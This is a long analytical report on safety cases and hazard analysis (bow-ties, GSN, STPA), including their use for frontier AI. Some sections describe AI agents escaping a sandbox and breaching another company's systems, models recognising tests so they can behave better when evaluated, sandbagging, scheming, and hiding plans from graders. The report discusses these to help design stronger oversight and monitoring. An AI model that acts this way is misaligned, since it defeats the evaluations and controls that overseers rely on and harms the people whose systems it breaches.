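Researchers have proposed several forms of argument for frontier models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, list published sketches and templates, many from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The main forms are:

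| Argument | Main claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot provide the dangerous help | Tests in which skilled people try hard to draw out the ability, and reasons to think the test tasks represent the real ones |
| Safeguards | Barriers stop people from using the dangerous ability | Attempts to defeat each barrier, with detection rates and response times |
| AI control | Safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them | Tests in which a model does try |
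| Alignment | The model does not try to cause harm | Training records, behavioural tests and records of use |
| Comparison | The model adds little to an existing risk | Measurements with and without the model |

("Control" in "AI control" means keeping a model in check, not a part of a barrier.)

An inability argument claims that the hazard is absent, so it needs no bow-tie. If the invented company's model could not help with attacks on computers, M2 to M5 would be unnecessary. The argument is attractive for weak models, but it is fragile. One successful demonstration refutes it, and testers who fail to draw out an ability may only have lacked the skill to do so.

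When a developer can no longer support an inability claim, it needs a safeguards argument. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined in August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, and extended its strictest monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve tools. OpenAI was right not to wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, because doubt about an inability claim is a reason to add barriers.

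Alignment claims are the hardest to support. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The team will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will examine four claims:

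1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

If the fourth claim is false, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence. In GSN, the author should therefore attach the fourth claim to the inference from the second and third, in a confidence argument, rather than treat all four as equal sub-goals.

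### Models that recognise tests

Test results are evidence of how a model will behave in use only if it behaves the same way during testing. Unlike a pedestrian detector, which cannot recognize that a dummy on a test track is part of a test, a frontier model may detect from the wording or setting that it is being evaluated, and then behave better than it otherwise would.

Let $a$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, and $b$ the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not recognise a test. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

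$$m = (1-a)\,b.$$

Feakins and colleagues cite a 2025 result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which a training method reduced scheming (covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's) from over 10% to under 1%. The training may have made the models much less inclined to scheme. But a model would also score 1% if it had learned to recognise 90% of the tests and behave well in those, while still scheming in 10% of the rest. A safety case that cites this fall needs separate evidence that the models had not become better at recognising tests.

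A model's ability to recognise tests also reduces the amount of evidence they provide. As with the pedestrian detector, 3,000 independent tests without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 1,000. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and they support a limit of only about one in 100. If it recognised all of them, there is no evidence of that behaviour.

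The same problem affects inability arguments, because a model might hide an ability. OpenAI's framework includes tiers of loss-of-control risk, which OpenAI calls exploratory. One example of the lowest tier is a model that, if prompted, can understand that it is being evaluated, and that may subtly underperform when instructed to. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations. For a second-tier model, a test that found no dangerous ability would be very weak evidence that the model lacked it.

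Evaluators can check a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it recognises a test. This gives only a lower bound on how often it does, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds for blocking progress, and prevent automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during training. If graders can see it, a model that writes down a plan to cheat may score lower for writing it down, and training could teach it to hide the plan.

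Evidence from ordinary use partly avoids the problem of models recognising tests. Apollo's third claim relies on this kind of evidence, but ordinary work may rarely give a model the opportunity to do serious harm.

### Joining the developer's case to the deployer's

A hospital that summarises patients' notes cannot test a frontier model for every catastrophic ability, and the model's developer cannot foresee the hospital's procedures. Habli and colleagues propose a GSN structure that could hold both kinds of argument. They call it the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and it has four parts:

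- An ethics argument weighs safety against other principles such as privacy and fairness.
- A system safety argument covers the hazards of the wider system and the measures that control them, including human oversight.
- An argument about purpose-specific models covers those trained for one task, using AMLAS.
- An argument about general-purpose models covers dangerous capabilities and guardrails, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and attempts to defeat the guardrails.

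The hospital's bow-tie would belong with the system safety argument. One threat is that the summary omits an allergy, and one barrier is that the pharmacy software checks each prescription against the original record. The developer's argument that the model cannot help to build a weapon is not evidence of how often the model omits allergies, so the hospital still has to test it on medical notes.

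The BIG structure helps a reviewer notice this gap but provides no guidance on filling it. Habli and colleagues describe the available templates for the general-purpose part as preliminary.

Lee and colleagues, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, classify claims, arguments and evidence, and offer reusable patterns for four situations: developers discover a model's abilities through testing, evaluators have no agreed right answers, the model keeps changing, or a decision depends on whether a risk crosses a threshold. They use Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, but an author could express the same reasoning in GSN.

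Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Experts may disagree about which bid is best, so there may be no right answer to score the system against. For such cases, Lee and colleagues suggest arguing from a comparison, for instance that the AI system is no worse than the existing process. This argument is weak if nobody has shown that the existing process is acceptable. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' sepsis data, for example, would be a doubtful baseline.

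### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier safety cases have borrowed the name of an established method without enough of its content. Their main complaint is that these safety cases have mostly been written after training, to argue that the model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, nuclear power and other established fields, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they don't crash during tests.

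This is a fair criticism, but evidence from development is weaker for a neural network than for an aircraft. An engineer who thickens a wing spar can calculate how much stronger it will be. In the sepsis study, meeting the requirements for building the model did not prevent dangerous jumps in dose. A safety case for a frontier model needs a record of training decisions, but much of the argument would still have to depend on test results.

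Feakins and colleagues also question where developers draw the line around hazards, asking whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. They add that a risk assessment multiplies probability by severity, so even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to give an infinite risk. They answer with the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This does not solve the problem as they state it, because no finite cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. Someone would first have to assign the catastrophe a finite severity or set a maximum acceptable probability for it.

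A GSN argument illustrates the approach. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that goal are two "hazardous events": deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. For each, the argument covers controls during development, during deployment and afterwards.

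A bow-tie would have improved this argument. A capability is part of the hazard in CCPS's terms, not an event. The top event would be the model giving someone dangerous help. Naming that event would force the author to separate the measures that prevent the help from those that limit the harm afterwards. The top goal is also absolute, although the paper defines a safety case as showing that a system is *acceptably* safe.

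### Who uses the notations

GSN is well established in some older industries. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. Frontier AI has no comparable record. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers helped write a Claims-Arguments-Evidence template for arguing that a model cannot assist with cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues criticise that template for supporting one claim directly with evidence, without an argument to connect them.

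Developers have adopted the idea of a safety case more readily than bow-tie diagrams or GSN. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time as requiring an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's governance framework sets out its risk tiers in tables and its safeguards in prose. It also commits the company to documenting why it accepts a risk and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. In GSN, an author would record this information as context and assumptions.

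The sources reviewed for this report contain no published bow-tie linked to a GSN case for any frontier model. They are mainly a few research papers and OpenAI's public documents, so another developer, a national institute or a standards body may have produced one.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed moving the safety case to an earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

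The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Bu Shuqing, in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines"), describes the review process:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
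3. Senior leaders review the case, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.

The dissent report would be a good source of defeaters, although its author works for the same company. The guidelines address part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism because they apply before training ends. But they do not cover internal or external deployment, so a model that passed this review would still need another argument before release.

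In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the proposals would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. But he doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of risks. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, though this does not show how good they are.

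### The claims behind the Hugging Face incident

One reason for the new guidelines was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a bow-tie, the hazard would be running agents that are able to attack computers, the top event would be that they act outside the sandbox, and the consequence would be the breach. A safety case written beforehand would have needed to support at least four claims about barriers:

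- **The sandbox contains the agents.** OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. If they fail, this is evidence about those models, but a more capable one might succeed.
- **Monitoring covers every run that could cause harm.** Help Net Security reports that the new alert requirements apply to all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools, for models at or above the capability of one called Sol. The argument would have to show that less capable models are safe without them.
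- **The monitor raises the alarm in time.** OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach.
- **Somebody stops the agents.** Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Evidence for this claim would include unannounced drills, especially at night and after a run of false alarms.

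The argument would also have to show that agents outside the sandbox could not disable the monitor, because otherwise the barriers would not be independent.

The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring in response to the same incident. A second incident, in September, is better evidence because it happened during live training. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

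The time available also depends on how fast the agents work. An alert after 30 minutes and a decision 30 minutes later would have stopped the July agents with more than a day to spare. But agents that reached another company's systems in 45 minutes would have done so before the deadline for pausing them, even if the monitor and the staff had both met their targets.

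## Which causes of harm do the diagrams miss?

The claims about OpenAI's sandbox and monitor all concern barriers that might fail. In a bow-tie, an accident happens only when a threat arises and every barrier in its path fails. But people can also be harmed when every part of a system does what its designers required, and such accidents are easy to leave out of a bow-tie.

### A collision in which nothing fails

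Suppose the campus shuttle gets a new feature. When the detector reports someone standing at the kerb, the shuttle slows from 20 to 10 km/h. A remote operator watches the video and can send a "resume speed" command if the person does not seem about to cross. Over a term, people and software adapt to one another:

- Students learn that the shuttle slows down for them, and begin to cross closer in front of it.
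- The operator finds that most people at the kerb are only chatting, and sends the command sooner.
- The company retrains the detector on the shuttle's recordings, counting each "resume speed" command as a sign that slowing down was unnecessary. The new version slows the shuttle for fewer people.

On a wet day, a student who expects a slow shuttle steps out 7 metres in front of one travelling at 20 km/h. The detector reports the student at once and the brakes work, but the shuttle needs 10 metres to stop. At 10 km/h it would have needed at most 5 metres, because halving the speed halves the distance covered before the brakes act and quarters the distance covered while braking.

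The detector, the brakes and the operator have all met their requirements. The collision is also missing from the shuttle's bow-tie, whose top event is the shuttle driving towards a pedestrian the detector has *not* reported. An engineer who foresaw the problem could draw a second bow-tie whose top event is the shuttle being too close to a pedestrian to stop, with "Pedestrian steps out late" as one of the threats. But that diagram still wouldn't show that people had learned to step out late because the shuttle drives cautiously.

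The UK's Civil Aviation Authority regards a finished bow-tie as a snapshot of the risks as understood at the time, and its *How to develop a bowtie risk model* advises companies to keep reviewing it. Reviewers would catch this problem only if they asked how the students' behaviour had changed. Unlike in practical drift, nobody has relaxed a barrier, so the problem would not appear in a record of barrier failures.

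### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long criticised this view of accidents. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that HAZOP, fault trees and bow-ties assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete. Engineers developed these tools for equipment that wears out and breaks, but software usually causes an accident by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. Many operators also now supervise automation, and they make mistakes because they are confused about what it is doing.

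Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Too much liquid had collected in a separation vessel, so an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep the liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

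Leveson stresses that the protection devices worked as designed. The plant's staff and designers had thought the reaction was impossible because earlier tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests.

The example is strong, but it counts less against bow-ties in particular than Leveson suggests. Under CCPS's rules, a relief device that is too small for the pressure is not an effective barrier, so a careful team could have rejected it. A threat in a bow-tie also doesn't have to be a failure. Fading daylight is a threat to the shuttle, even though nothing has broken. The deeper problem at Moerdijk was a false belief, and analysts who think a reaction is impossible may leave it out whatever method they use. Leveson recommends recording such assumptions during the hazard analysis and watching for changes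 that could make them false, such as a new catalyst.

### One step of STPA

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a computer or a management team, sends commands to some process and receives feedback about it. Accidents can happen when the feedback is missing, late or wrong, because the controller then acts on a false picture of the process. Her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

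1. Agree on the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive.
3. Look for ways in which each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The table applies the third step to the "resume speed" command.

| How the command can be unsafe | In the shuttle example |
|---|---|
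| The operator does not send it | The shuttle crawls along the path, and impatient cyclists overtake into oncoming traffic |
| The operator sends it when it is dangerous | Someone at the kerb is about to cross |
| The operator sends it too early or too late | The video is two seconds old, and the person has already stepped out |
| It stays in force too long or ends too soon | The command lasts 30 seconds, long enough for the shuttle to reach another group at full speed |

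None of these dangers is in the shuttle's bow-tie, and none of them needs a broken part.

In the fourth step, the analysts ask why the operator would send the command when someone is about to cross. One answer is that the operator still assumes students will wait for a moving shuttle, as they did at the start of term. The video shows who is at the kerb now, but not that students have been crossing closer to the shuttle each week. The company could therefore give operators a weekly report of how close students are crossing. It could also stop using the operators' commands as training labels and lower the speed limit in the rain.

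The bow-tie still has the advantage of showing at a glance that the lidar brake is the last barrier before an injury, which readers would have to work out from a list of unsafe commands. Analysts using STPA would also find the muddy lens only when they examined a different command, the one to brake.

STPA can produce a lot of paperwork. A system with 20 commands needs at least 80 checks in the third step alone, and each unsafe command can have several explanations. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially. The second step, modelling the control structure, matters most for quality. Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi point out in work on semi-automated trains that an STPA analysis is only as good as this model. If the shuttle's analysts left out the team that retrains the detector, they would probably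 miss that team's part in the collision.

STPA may also need changes to handle learned components. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that analysts have to adapt STPA for AI systems, partly because these systems' capabilities can be probabilistic and spread across several components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes an extended version called DeepSTPA.

### What analysts found with each method

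*Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes* (2019) applies both methods to an automated system that manages water quality in a small hydroponics installation:

| | Bow-tie | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Main output | 22 preventive and 7 recovery barriers | 204 causal factors, leading to 94 countermeasures |
| Level of detail | Broad requirements | Specific measures for software, hardware and user information |
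| Particular strength | Separates prevention from recovery | Reveals several hazards with no visible link to the bow-tie's barriers |

The counts of 204 causal factors and 29 barriers don't show that STPA found seven times as much, because a causal factor is a reason something might go wrong, and a barrier is a measure that may deal with many such reasons. STPA's 94 countermeasures are closer in kind to the 29 barriers, but one broad barrier could include several specific countermeasures. The "several hazards" in the last row are the best evidence for STPA here, because they concern what the bow-tie left out.

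*A Comparison of the Bow-Tie and STAMP Approaches* (Chatzimichailidou, Ward and colleagues, 2018) applied both methods to surgical instruments left inside patients after doctors insert a tube into a large vein. STAMP is Leveson's theory of accidents, on which STPA is based. The bow-tie showed which activities kept each control working and who was responsible for it. The STAMP analysis revealed safety rules that the supervisor of the procedure was not enforcing. The researchers found it useful to combine the two.

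A study of a fertiliser plant seems more decisive, and Leveson calls it the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. An expert HAZOP team examined the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before start-up and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later occurred, partly because the design lacked a valve cut-off that the HAZOP had not called for. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire then analysed the same design and identified the causes, with less than half the people and less than half the time. The result matters for bow-ties too, because engineers often take the threats in a bow-tie from a HAZOP.

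However, the researchers compared the methods on a plant where the HAZOP was already known to have missed something important, so STPA could only match or beat it on that point. A fairer test would apply both methods to a random sample of new plants and wait to see which accidents each had missed. Leveson herself says that scientific comparisons are only beginning in the process industry.

Aviation regulators have also tried STPA. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project with about 20 experts from the FAA and others from European, Brazilian and international bodies. The participants used STPA on real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods, and found flaws that those teams had missed. Most also believed STPA would have caught the automation and human-factors problems of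 the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. Their belief is weak evidence, since they already knew about the crashes. Thomas also has an interest in the method, because he and Leveson wrote its main guide, the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

In the most relevant study for machine learning, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) by applying both to a text-to-image system. In FMEA, analysts list the ways each part or step could fail and score the risk. The study covered the preparation of training data, the model's connection to other models, and its use by artists. It drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts. Each analysis of one stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

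Neither method was designed to find social and ethical risks, but analysts found them with both, along with technical faults. This is some evidence against the view that methods based on failures miss such harms. The analysts' choice of what to examine may matter as much as the method. The comparison is limited because the same person led all six analyses and could have carried ideas from one method to the other.

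None of these studies compares a bow-tie with STPA on a learned model. Together they give good reason to think that STPA finds hazards other methods miss, but they do not show how often.

### The SafeTeam report

SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) goes further than these studies, concluding that the bow-tie "is not an appropriate technique" for assessing the risks of higher levels of automation. SafeTeam is a European project developing digital assistants for aviation, such as a tool that predicts unstable landing approaches. The report recommends considering alternatives that reflect the uncertainty of learned models, and continuing research on human factors such as pilots' confidence in the tools.

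The conclusion comes from a two-day workshop that the CAA hosted in September 2024 for 21 members of the consortium. They found that bow-ties were good at showing simple cause and effect but poor at showing systems that learn or interactions between people and machines. According to the agenda, they spent the first morning learning the method, then had 90 minutes to apply it to one of the project's AI tools. The second day covered human factors, including 90 minutes on how to fit them into a bow-tie. The workshop did not test any other method on the same tools.

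The report's alternatives include STPA, Bayesian networks, GSN and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. GSN is an odd choice because it is a way to present an argument, not to find hazards. The report also suggests fault trees as a complementary tool, but a fault tree is roughly the left half of a bow-tie and has much the same limits.

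SafeTeam's conclusion is plausible as a warning against using a bow-tie alone, but the workshop provides too little evidence to reject the method. The CAA's specialists have not formally reviewed or endorsed the recommendations, and the report leaves the choice of method to later work, when the tools are more mature.

### Different things called a bow-tie

Any verdict on "the bow-tie" also depends on which version people mean. *The bowtie method* (2016), a review of the published literature, finds no consistent approach to the method and describes two main types. Quantitative bow-ties usually join a fault tree to an event tree to calculate the risk, while qualitative ones use simpler chains of cause and effect to explain it. The review proposes keeping both types and having authors state which one they use.

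A label would help, but quality can vary just as much within each type. CCPS published its handbook partly to improve the quality of the diagrams. A study that finds gaps in one team's bow-tie or STPA analysis may therefore show only that the team did it poorly. Both teams in the fertiliser study were experienced, which is one of its strengths.

### Harms without a top event

Some harms have no moment at which someone loses control. Suppose doctors follow a sepsis model's advice for five years and slowly lose the ability to choose doses themselves. An analyst could draw this as a degradation factor on the clinician barrier, since less skilled doctors will catch fewer of the model's mistakes. But a bow-tie about the model's recommendations does not cover the harm to patients if the hospital switches the model off and they have to depend on doctors who are less skilled than they used to be.

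The analyst could instead invent a top event, such as more than 10% of doctors failing a yearly dosing test without the model's help. This threshold gives the hospital something to measure and a reason to act. But it also makes a gradual decline look like a sudden event, and patients may suffer before the failure rate reaches 10%.

Unequal error rates are a different problem. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the people in the shuttle's path. The detector misses 5% of them and 0.05% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is

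$$0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.001,$$

which just meets the limit of one in 1,000, even though a wheelchair user is 100 times as likely to be missed. Every one of these misses is a top event in the shuttle's bow-tie. The unfairness is not an event at all, because it only appears when someone compares the groups. GSN handles this harm better. An author can write a goal that no group's miss rate exceeds one in 1,000 and cite separate test results for each group.

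Researchers who study the most capable AI models have rejected the bow-tie partly for this reason. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, consider how an AI company could lose control of coding agents it uses internally. They argue that a bow-tie needs a clear triggering event, which may not exist if the company loses control gradually. They instead used STPA, FRAM and a related method for early designs to analyse an invented company based on public documents.

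Carlucci and colleagues found that these documents name someone who can expand a model's internal use before an audit, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. A team drawing a bow-tie could easily miss this gap, because it would draw the barriers that exist and might not ask who can order a new one. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have such a person without disclosing it. They also expect that other analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards.

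### "A bow-tie only summarises"

Supporters of the bow-tie can reply that most of this criticism is misplaced, because the diagram is meant for analysing hazards that a team has already found. CCPS expects the team to identify hazards by other means before drawing a bow-tie, and a guide from BowTiePro, which sells bow-tie software, starts from risks that a company has found through audits, incident reports and front-line staff. *STPA and Bowtie risk analysis study* uses STPA to find the risk scenarios for a team of robots and a bow-tie to evaluate them.

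This is the best way to use the two methods, and the reply is right that a summary is not to blame for gaps in its source. But if a bow-tie only summarises, a neat and full diagram is no evidence that the team searched well, because it will lack whatever the earlier method missed. It can also leave out hazards that the team did find. "The operator has no way to see that students are crossing closer" is a useful result of STPA, but it is neither a threat nor a barrier, so it is likely to stay in an appendix.

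Better hazard identification need not take much staff time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google says that doing the analysis at the start would probably have revealed the defects they found in time to prevent at least four major incidents.

### Arguing that the search was adequate

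A GSN argument built from a bow-tie has the same gaps, because Denney and Pai's rule creates goals only for the causes the team has identified. In the shuttle's argument, the evidence for G2 to G16 could be perfect and the student would still be hit. In *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani use STPA to identify the dangerous commands and GSN to explain why the system deals with them. The safety case's author still has to argue that the analysts did the STPA well.

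For the shuttle, this argument could be a new goal, G17, placed next to G2:

| Goal | Claim | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| G17 | The search for causes of injury was adequate for this shuttle on this campus | G18, G19, G20, G21 |
| G18 | The team looked for dangers from working parts as well as from failures | Solution: HAZOP and STPA records |
| G19 | The analysts' picture of who controls the shuttle matches daily practice | Solution: two weeks of observing operators and engineers |
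| G20 | The assumptions behind the analysis still hold | Solution: monthly figures, including how close people cross |
| G21 | A second team working separately found few new causes | Solution: comparison of the two lists |

G19 would reveal the retraining on operators' commands, which may not appear in any official procedure. G20 would have warned of the collision, because the crossing distances shrank for weeks beforehand.

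The comparison for G21 can also give a rough estimate of how many causes both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If one team finds 30 causes, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all causes, there are 24/0.6 = 40 in total. The two teams found 36 between them, so about four remain.

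The estimate assumes that the teams' searches are independent and that every cause is equally easy to find. If both teams share a false belief, as the people at Moerdijk did, neither will list the danger it hides, and the estimate will be too low. If one team uses HAZOP and the other uses STPA, their lists may overlap less because the teams are looking for different things, which would make the estimate too high. A low estimate is therefore weak support for G17, but a high one is a good reason to keep looking before anyone rides in the shuttle.

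## Do structured safety arguments help people judge safety correctly?

Someone still has to read the shuttle's argument, G17 included, and decide whether to let passengers on board. Supporters of GSN and safety cases claim that the diagrams help readers understand an argument, that they help reviewers find its faults, and that the whole process makes systems safer. One claim can be true without the others, since a reader may understand a diagram perfectly and still miss the flaw in it, and a reviewer may find a flaw that doesn't affect whether anyone gets hurt.

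### Understanding the diagrams

Advocates of GSN usually argue that ordinary prose hides the structure of an argument. Holloway points out in *Safety Case Notations* that some people prefer words to pictures, and he outlines five ways to set out a safety argument as text. He calls these ideas preliminary.

Researchers could easily test which form works best. They could give engineers the shuttle's argument as a goal structure, indented text or ordinary prose, tell them that the lidar trials took place only in dry weather, and ask which claims are now in doubt. Small experiments of this kind may exist, but Habli and colleagues found very little research that evaluates safety-case methods.

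Most of the favourable evidence comes from people who already use the methods. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), a report for NASA, investigated how effective assurance cases are. Habli and colleagues take seven claims from the report, including that assurance cases organise information more effectively than conventional methods and cover more than those methods do alone. They add that its results rest entirely on a literature review and on what interviewees said about their own work. An engineer who has spent years on safety cases has reason to think well of them, and people can call a diagram clear but still answer questions about it incorrectly.

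The main benefit of a safety case may go to its author rather than its reader. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by helping engineers understand their own system better. A test of readers would not measure this effect.

### Finding faults

The best evidence on review is an older and very small study, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues' *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. The researchers found eight public safety arguments and chose three real safety cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers separately read all three and marked any reasoning they thought faulty, then agreed on a final list.

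| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing air traffic across all European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The argument in the first case included a claim of direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of the four supporting premises were only statements that parts of the training had been specified. In the third case, the argument was that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was, which left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The shuttle's shared brakes are the same kind of problem.

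The reviewers' lack of agreement is more worrying than the number of fallacies. Both reviewers had found only eight of the 45 fallacies on the final lists. In the first case, the four they both found were all uses of irrelevant reasons, and nearly all the fallacies of that type came from a single step that the argument repeated. They had no finds in common among the 13 fallacies of other types. Reviewer A stopped marking the repeated step after the first few times, which explains part of the disagreement. Even so, if one competent reviewer finds no fallacies, that is only weak evidence that the argument has none.

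The prose case had far fewer fallacies than the two GSN cases, but this is not evidence against GSN because the three systems were different, both GSN cases were preliminary, and faulty steps may be easier to see in a diagram. Someone would have to write the same argument in both forms to separate these explanations. Greenwell and colleagues studied only the form of the arguments, so their results do not show that any of the three systems was dangerous.

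Greenwell and colleagues used the results and five existing lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 for safety engineers. One is *arguing from ignorance*, in which an author treats a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it without showing that anyone looked for such evidence. The current GSN standard, by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, includes an example about an insulin pump that a patient might alter. One reason it gives for accepting this risk is that "there are no reports of patient tampering". Under Greenwell and colleagues' definition, that is a fallacy unless someone searched properly for such reports. The example also cites automatic checks inside the pump, which are a much better reason.

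Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would review arguments with and without a list of fallacies. Such trials would show whether knowing the fallacies helps people find them.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they decide whether to trust an assurance case. Most relied on peer review, checklists and defeaters (recorded reasons for doubt). These are sensible habits, but the interviews did not measure how often they lead to the right answer.

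### Calculating confidence

Such wide disagreement among reviewers is one reason to want a calculated confidence score. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, gives another (2017). DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software (level A) and 26 for level D. If meeting all 71 makes a compelling case, meeting 26 must make a weaker one, and a measure of confidence would show how much weaker.

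Many researchers have proposed such measures. Some use Bayesian networks, and others use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor assign part of their belief to "don't know". Rushby notes that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposals. They found that the methods can produce implausible results, and that supporters had usually given a worked example with a sensible answer instead of testing the method.

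An invented example shows how a reasonable-looking rule can fail. Suppose the shuttle has ten hazards. An assessor is 99% confident that the company has controlled nine of them, but only 10% confident about the tenth, because nobody has tested the brakes on ice. If the rule takes the average, overall confidence is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.99 + 0.10}{10} \approx 0.90.$$

The score is 90%, although the assessor thinks the shuttle will probably be unable to stop on ice. The company can improve it without doing any work on the brakes. If it splits each of the nine well-controlled hazards into three, and the assessor is 99% confident about each part, the average becomes

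$$\frac{27 \times 0.99 + 0.10}{28} \approx 0.96.$$

Multiplying avoids this problem but can give a more thorough argument a lower score. The product for the original ten hazards is about 0.09, which reflects the untested brakes. If the company tests the brakes on ice and confidence in the tenth hazard rises to 0.99, the product becomes $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. If the company then splits every hazard into three for a more careful analysis, and the assessor again gives each part 0.99, the product falls to $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$. Multiplication also treats the doubts as independent, when all ten might depend on the same hazard study.

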